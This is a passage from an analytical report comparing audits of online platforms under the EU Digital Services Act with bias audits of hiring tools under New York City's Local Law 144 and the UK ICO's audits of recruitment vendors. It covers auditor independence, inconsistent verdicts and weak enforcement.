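The auditors treated an investigation as a reason not to test, and the Delegated Regulation provides a further objection to this. It requires auditors to test algorithmic systems when they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance, and outside evidence can create such doubts. Holznagel thinks the opening of an investigation should count as such evidence, in which case it should have led the auditors to test more.

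Article 37(5) gives the auditors a partial answer, because it allows for cases where they cannot audit a duty or reach an opinion, provided they explain why. An auditor who knows that a regulator may hold contrary evidence could honestly be unable to reach reasonable assurance. That would justify withholding a conclusion, but the auditor could still run the tests and publish the results. The Commission would then have fresh evidence about the duties it was investigating.

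Auditors also disagree about how a disclaimer affects the overall opinion. In the second round, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because so many of their duties were under investigation. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty. X's opinion does not fit the regulation's test, which BDO quotes in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*. Under that test, an overall opinion is negative if at least one conclusion is negative.

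### X changes its auditor

FTI audited X in the first round without following the industry's guidance. The Commission had begun investigating X in December 2023, but FTI still reached conclusions on the duties under investigation. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative verdicts on systemic risk.

Some of FTI's criticisms were substantive. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X treated this purely as a way to reduce risk. FTI pointed out that leaving the posts up might also create risk, and expected X to assess both effects. X also said it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce the assessment.

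X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no verdict on the ten duties the Commission was investigating, and every verdict it gave was positive or positive with comments.

Several duties received different treatment from the two firms.

| Duty | FTI, August 2023 to August 2024 | BDO, August 2024 to June 2025 |
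|---|---|---|
| Report on disputes and suspensions, Article 24(1) | Figures missing | Positive, because the figures were in X's report |
| Explain the recommender's parameters, Article 27(1) | Explanation not clear or comprehensive enough | Positive, because the language was "plain and intelligible" |
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | Controls insufficient, because X relied on the age users entered | Positive |
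| Assess and reduce systemic risks, Articles 34(2) and 35(1) | Negative | No verdict |

X may have fixed some of the faults, probably including the one under Article 24(1), since an auditor can simply check whether the figures are in the report. The change on minors is harder to explain. BDO's evidence included X's 2023 risk assessment, which already existed when FTI found the controls insufficient. BDO also checked that X removes users under 13 and restricts advertising shown to users under 18, but its published procedures include no test of whether X detects children who give a false age.

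BDO also gave positive verdicts on duties that it could not test in practice. For 14 duties, X reported that no relevant case had occurred during the ten months, so BDO examined only the design of X's procedures. This is unsurprising for some duties, such as the duty to act when the Commission declares a crisis. But X also reported no case under the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. That is surprising for a platform of X's size, and an auditor could have searched a sample of posts to check.

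Albert sees X's change of auditor as an attempt to start again with a more deferential firm. The timing supports this, but X may have had ordinary reasons, such as price or a preference for an auditor that works to ISAE 3000. Some EU audit regimes require companies to rotate auditors, because a long relationship can make an auditor less critical. AliExpress was the only other service to switch. It seems to have gone the other way, from KPMG to FTI, since Zornetta cites an FTI audit of AliExpress from December 2025. A company that changes auditors is therefore not always looking for leniency.

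The DSA did nothing to prevent this result, whatever X's motive. The Commission could require a company that replaces a critical auditor to explain why, and require the new auditor to follow up each of the previous auditor's negative findings.

### Wikipedia goes from best to worst

In the first round, Wikipedia was the only service without a negative verdict. In the second, 23 per cent of its verdicts were negative, the highest share of any service, and another 42 per cent were positive with comments. A change of auditor cannot explain the increase in negative verdicts, because only X and AliExpress switched auditors.

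Part of the swing may come from how KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one verdict for each article, and KPMG applied that verdict to every duty in the article. Article 16, for example, has six paragraphs, so if Wikipedia failed only the one on notifying people of decisions, KPMG would have recorded six negatives. This could exaggerate the number of failures, but Wikipedia must have failed some duties.

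The first audit may also have been too lenient. Zornetta points out that it found that Wikipedia complied with a duty to use the Commission's templates for transparency reports, although the legislation creating the templates had not yet taken effect. The auditor may therefore not have examined the other duties closely. Alternatively, Wikipedia's practices may have worsened, or the auditor may have asked for more evidence in the second year. KPMG's analysis does not give the reasons for the negative verdicts, so the percentages alone cannot show which explanation is right.

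### Did the Commission agree with X's auditors?

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches. Both auditors examined X while the Commission's investigation was under way, so their opinions can be compared with the decision.

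| Duty | FTI | BDO | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deceptive design, Article 25(1) | X had no established process for finding manipulative designs | No verdict | Breach: the paid blue checkmark deceives users |
| Keep a public repository of advertisements, Article 39 | X largely complied, but searching the repository could be impractical | No verdict | Breach: the repository is not transparent or reliably accessible |
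| Give researchers access to public data, Article 40(12) | X complied | No verdict | Breach |

FTI and the Commission both criticised X on deceptive design, but for different reasons. FTI looked at whether X had a procedure for catching manipulative designs, while the Commission looked at the blue checkmark, which anyone can pay for without X meaningfully verifying who they are. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports the Commission's view that this exposes users to scams and impersonation. FTI's summary of its findings does not mention this problem.

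FTI checked that the advertising repository existed and contained the required information. It noticed that the search function was poor and the download file unwieldy, but treated these as matters for improvement. The Commission considered whether researchers and campaigners could use the repository to investigate advertising, and decided that they could not. FTI and the Commission relied on some of the same facts but reached different conclusions because they gave different weight to the purpose of the duty.

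The clearest disagreement between an auditor and the Commission is over researchers' access to X's data. FTI found X compliant after reviewing its internal processes, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. The Commission had already reached a preliminary finding that X was not compliant. FTI could have tested compliance better by asking a few researchers to apply for data and recording what happened.

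Even the most critical auditor of the first round therefore missed or excused much of what the Commission later penalised. But this comparison covers only three duties at one company, and the Commission chose to investigate them because it already suspected a breach. The Commission also had about two years to investigate, while FTI had a little over five months to cover the whole DSA. FTI reported that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had limited its evidence in some areas. The EU courts can also overturn the Commission's decision.

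The comparison also leaves out FTI's most important findings, which were its negative verdicts on X's systemic risk duties. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not decided whether X had breached those duties, so nobody could yet say whether FTI was right.

### What changes in the third round

Auditors in the third round, due in late 2026, have more material. New rules on researchers' access to data took effect in October 2025. Many platforms have also signed a revised code of conduct on disinformation, which has 44 commitments for auditors to examine.

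The most useful change is the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the duty to protect minors under Article 28(1). According to the guidelines, asking users for their age is not enough, and platforms must verify age where the content is high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and they do not directly define "reasonable certainty" in the separate ban on profiling minors for advertising. But an auditor that finds a platform relying on stated ages no longer has to choose between the platform's definition and its own. If the auditor still gives a positive verdict, it should have to explain why the Commission's guidance does not apply.

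## What have audits of hiring tools in New York and the United Kingdom shown?

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves less room for interpretation than the Digital Services Act because it prescribes the calculation that an auditor of a hiring tool must carry out. The UK's data protection regulator instead audited vendors of similar tools against broad principles such as fairness. New York's law produced few public audits, and the city hardly checked them. The UK audits found a wider range of problems, but they covered only companies that had agreed to take part.

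### What the New York law requires

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, sets out the minimum content of a bias audit. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, and then calculates the impact ratios. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

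The employer must publish a summary containing:

- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool;
- the source of the data and an explanation of it;
- the number of applicants in each group, and the number whose group is unknown;
- the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 to publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but the department does not enforce them and refers such complaints to the city's human rights commission.

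Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to request a reasonable accommodation, such as for a disability. An applicant who simply prefers to have a person read her CV has no right to this under Local Law 144, although some law firms describe the provision as a right to opt out.

Legislators expected that publicity would let applicants avoid employers with poor figures, and that employers and vendors would improve their tools to protect their reputations. This can work only if employers publish the figures and the figures describe what happens to applicants.

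### Who decides whether a tool is covered?

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way.

Suppose two employers buy the same CV-ranking tool. One weights the tool's score at 40 per cent, and a skills test and a recruiter's rating at 30 per cent each. The other weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs a bias audit, unless the second uses the score to overrule the other two measures. Applicants can't see the weights, so they can't tell which kind of employer they are dealing with.

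This test was controversial from the start. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Campaign groups frequently asked the city to delete the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them.

The law also does not cover tools that search CV databases or invite people to apply, because it protects only people who have already applied for a specific job. A tool that never shows a vacancy to women, as in the Facebook cases, would therefore need no audit.

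### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 student investigators to look for audits as a job seeker would. About five months after enforcement began, the students checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent).

These figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have sent its notices by email. It may also have carried out an audit and chosen not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but not that it didn't.

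Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A published impact ratio well below 0.80 could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. The survey was done before many employers had found an auditor, so it probably understates how many complied later.

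*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer search, which took hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports containing 116 bias audits by early November 2024. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had an audit. According to an industry report, over 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

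New York City keeps no central register of audits, and some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. An applicant checking whether an employer's figures had improved would often have found only the latest set.

### What the published figures can hide

According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright's team collected were above 0.80. The share across all audits may be lower, because the employers with the best results had the most reason to publish. For example, if 60 of 100 employers got good results, and 90 per cent of those 60 published but only 10 per cent of the other 40 did, the public would see 54 good audits and four bad ones. About 93 per cent of the published audits would be good, compared with 60 per cent of all the audits.

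An honest employer can also publish a figure that fails to show a disparity. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the law's metrics for not reflecting how employers use the tools. For example, if a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, or exact parity. But if the recruiter interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of those are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

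Pooling data can have a similar effect. An employer may rely on an audit that combines its data with other employers' data, even if they use the tool to hire for different kinds of jobs. Suppose a bank's tool selects 100 of 250 men and 50 of 250 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.50. A warehouse company uses the same tool to select 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,375 of 5,000 women. The bank can then publish the ratio for the pooled data, which is 0.93.

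The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Among 10,000 applicants, this could exclude a group of 199 people, which is enough to reveal a large gap. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold once the researchers allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown.

The impact ratio is still useful. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a ratio of 0.50 based on an employer's own applicants is a good reason to investigate. But Local Law 144 sets the formula while leaving employers and auditors considerable freedom over the data.

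### What auditors said about the law

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think the law worked well. One compared it to the first pancake, which is "always pretty awful in the pan" but necessary for the later ones.

Getting data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. The law binds employers, but vendors often hold the data, and some refused to release it or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The same auditor said the city gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows" that made a tool look excellent.

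Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race, and a few wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. New York City prohibits auditors from guessing these characteristics, but interviewees said auditors often inferred them from names anyway. One client without data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women, because half of the population is. If an auditor applied that split to both the selected and the rejected applicants, the impact ratio would be 1.0 whatever the tool did.

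The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some only calculated the figures, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias, or certified other people's audits. One auditor thought working closely with clients led to better data and therefore a better audit. Others believed anyone who gives advice is no longer independent. Some employers had asked another department in their own organization to do the audit, although the city's guidance clearly rules this out.

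Several interviewees said that the law had prompted clients to document their tools and adopt better practices, and one said that staff outside the technical teams had gained a say in how their company used AI. The interviewees sell auditing services, and the study did not include applicants. But they had little commercial reason to invent weaknesses in the law, because a reputation for unreliable audits would not bring them more work, although stricter enforcement would.

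### The state audits the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested its complaints system and re-examined some of its work.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in this period, as Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's test calls to 311, the city's helpline, suggest one reason there were so few. When callers tried to complain about a hiring tool, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

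Even with better call handling, applicants could still have struggled to complain. The city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which they are unlikely to know unless the employer tells them. Employers that ignore the law completely are therefore among the hardest to complain about.

The Comptroller also looked at 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential ones, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had published the results. The state and the city differed this much even though the law prescribes a formula. Reviewers must still use judgment to decide whether an auditor is independent or the data is adequate.

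Much of the gap probably came from differences in how carefully each body looked. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The 17 findings are only potential violations, and all 32 companies had published an audit, so the review did not cover employers that had published none.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. The department promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

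The department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The point about resources is reasonable, but the lack of evidence is a weak argument because the department waited for complaints and received only two. *Null Compliance* attributes this passivity partly to the law, which it describes as giving the department no proactive powers of investigation. The Comptroller, however, concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

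### A stricter approach in 2026

The city's politics have since changed. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

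This is a clear break from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's earlier approach, which it called "education-first" in testimony to the city council. The change does not yet show that employers are complying with Local Law 144, since the department's early priorities also included subscriptions and pricing.

In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within the department, with its own complaints portal. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. In June, state legislators passed a bill that would require listed companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees, to report each year how AI affects their hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). The bill could help identify who uses these tools.

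The lack of a pass mark may also matter less now. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that employers can be liable for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless they have specific evidence to justify using it. A poor impact ratio could therefore lead to a lawsuit, which gives employers another reason not to publish it.

### The UK regulator audits the vendors

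The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK, including the UK GDPR. It can audit algorithms itself (Groves, 2024, *Code & conduct*), so it does not depend on a company to hire an auditor. In November 2024 it published *AI Tools in Recruitment*, a report on its audits of companies that develop or supply software for finding, screening and selecting candidates. The companies agreed to the audits, which took place in 2023 and 2024.

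The ICO did not calculate a prescribed metric. It examined whether vendors followed the principles of data protection law:

- **Fairness and accuracy.** Does the vendor test its tool for errors and bias, and act on the results?
- **Transparency.** Do candidates know that AI is processing their data, and how?
- **Data minimisation and purpose limitation.** Does the vendor collect only what it needs, and use it only for the purpose it gave?
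- **Accountability.** Has the vendor assessed the risks, identified a lawful basis for using the data, and agreed with recruiters who is responsible for what?

The ICO found that some vendors monitored accuracy and bias, but that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with particular protected characteristics. Other tools estimated a candidate's sex or ethnicity, sometimes from only a name. Vendors often wanted these estimates to check for bias, but the ICO considered them too inaccurate for that. Vendors had also often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge.

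Bias checks of this kind can substantially understate a disparity, because random errors in guessing people's sex make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.50, and the vendor's software guesses the sex of 20 per cent of each group incorrectly. The vendor will record 45 of 100 "men" and 30 of 100 "women" as selected, so the ratio will appear to be 0.67.

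Some tools gathered far more data than they needed. They copied people's details from job sites and social networks, combined them into large databases, and kept them indefinitely, usually without those people knowing. Some vendors also claimed to be only processors, which handle data on a recruiter's behalf. In fact they were using the data for their own purposes, which gave them much greater legal responsibility.

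The ICO made 296 recommendations, such as asking candidates for demographic information instead of guessing it, and explaining clearly how the AI uses their data. The companies accepted 97 per cent of the recommendations in full and 3 per cent in part. This acceptance rate is high, but it doesn't show whether the companies made the changes. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how demanding each recommendation was, since rewriting a privacy notice is much easier than rebuilding a database.

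The ICO published questions for employers to ask before buying a hiring tool, and its June 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics made automated recruitment decisions a priority. That month, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxes the restrictions on fully automated decisions but keeps safeguards, including the right to contest a decision and have a person review it. Vendors may therefore find it easier to automate hiring decisions, which makes it more important that their explanations are accurate.

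### Comparing the two approaches

| | New York City | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Employers that accept that the law covers their tool, or their vendors | Vendors that agreed to take part |
| Auditor | A firm that the employer or vendor pays | The regulator |
| Criteria | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Principles of data protection law |
| Publicity | A summary for each tool, usually on the employer's website | One report on all the audits, without company names |
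| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Follow-up | A new audit each year, but no duty under this law to fix a disparity | Recommendations that the vendors accept or reject |

The audits found different things partly because they used different criteria. An impact ratio for sex or race cannot show that a vendor copied people's profiles without telling them, or that a tool disadvantages disabled applicants. It may also miss the filters that the ICO found. Groves and colleagues point out that the New York definition covers machine learning but not weights that people set by hand, even if they set them to discriminate.

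Impact ratios, though imperfect, also let a New York applicant who finds two published audits compare the results. The ICO's report does not identify which vendor let recruiters filter people by protected characteristics, so British applicants cannot make that kind of comparison. The ICO could have published each vendor's results while still auditing against principles, so its criteria do not fully explain this difference. Vendors may have agreed to cooperate only if they remained anonymous.

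New York's low publication rate has more to do with the law's scope and enforcement than with its formula, the impact ratio. The city could keep that formula but cover every tool that scores applicants, require employers to file their audits in a public register, and inspect a random sample of employers each year. Outsiders could then tell which employers were exempt and which had ignored the law.

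A precise rule against using guesses about race or sex achieves little if nobody checks how auditors obtained their data. New York explicitly bans such guesses in bias audits, yet auditors there told researchers that the practice continued. UK law has no explicit ban, so the ICO had to reason from general principles, but it found the practice and told vendors to stop.

Principles alone cannot explain the ICO's more critical findings. The Digital Services Act also relies on broad duties, yet its auditors have rarely questioned how the platforms that pay them define those duties. The ICO did not need future business from the organisations it audited, and it could interpret the law with some authority. If vendors had hired accounting firms to audit them against the same principles, the results might have looked more like those of Facebook's audit.

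The UK approach is hard to extend to every vendor because the ICO's staff can examine only a limited number of companies in depth. Those that volunteer may also be more careful than the rest. But the ICO can compel an audit by issuing an assessment notice, so it could use the voluntary audits to learn what to look for and then inspect vendors that would not volunteer. New York's annual calculation is cheap enough to require of every employer, and could help a regulator decide which tools to inspect.

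### Were applicants treated more fairly afterwards?

Neither the New York studies nor the ICO's report measured whether applicants were treated more fairly afterwards. A rise in published impact ratios from one year to the next would not prove this either, because the employer may have changed its data or its auditor, received applications from different people, or stopped publishing figures for its worst tool.

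New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. To find unfair rejections, the researchers would need to follow unsuccessful applicants as well as people who already have jobs.

A regulator could test for improvement by submitting the same set of paired CVs to a tool before an audit and again a year later. It would also need to test similar unaudited tools this way, because vendors may improve their products anyway. It should also compare who gets interviews and job offers, because recruiters could add a disparity even if the tool's scores were equal across groups. In the Dutch student-grant case, employees added a large disparity after the algorithm had run.
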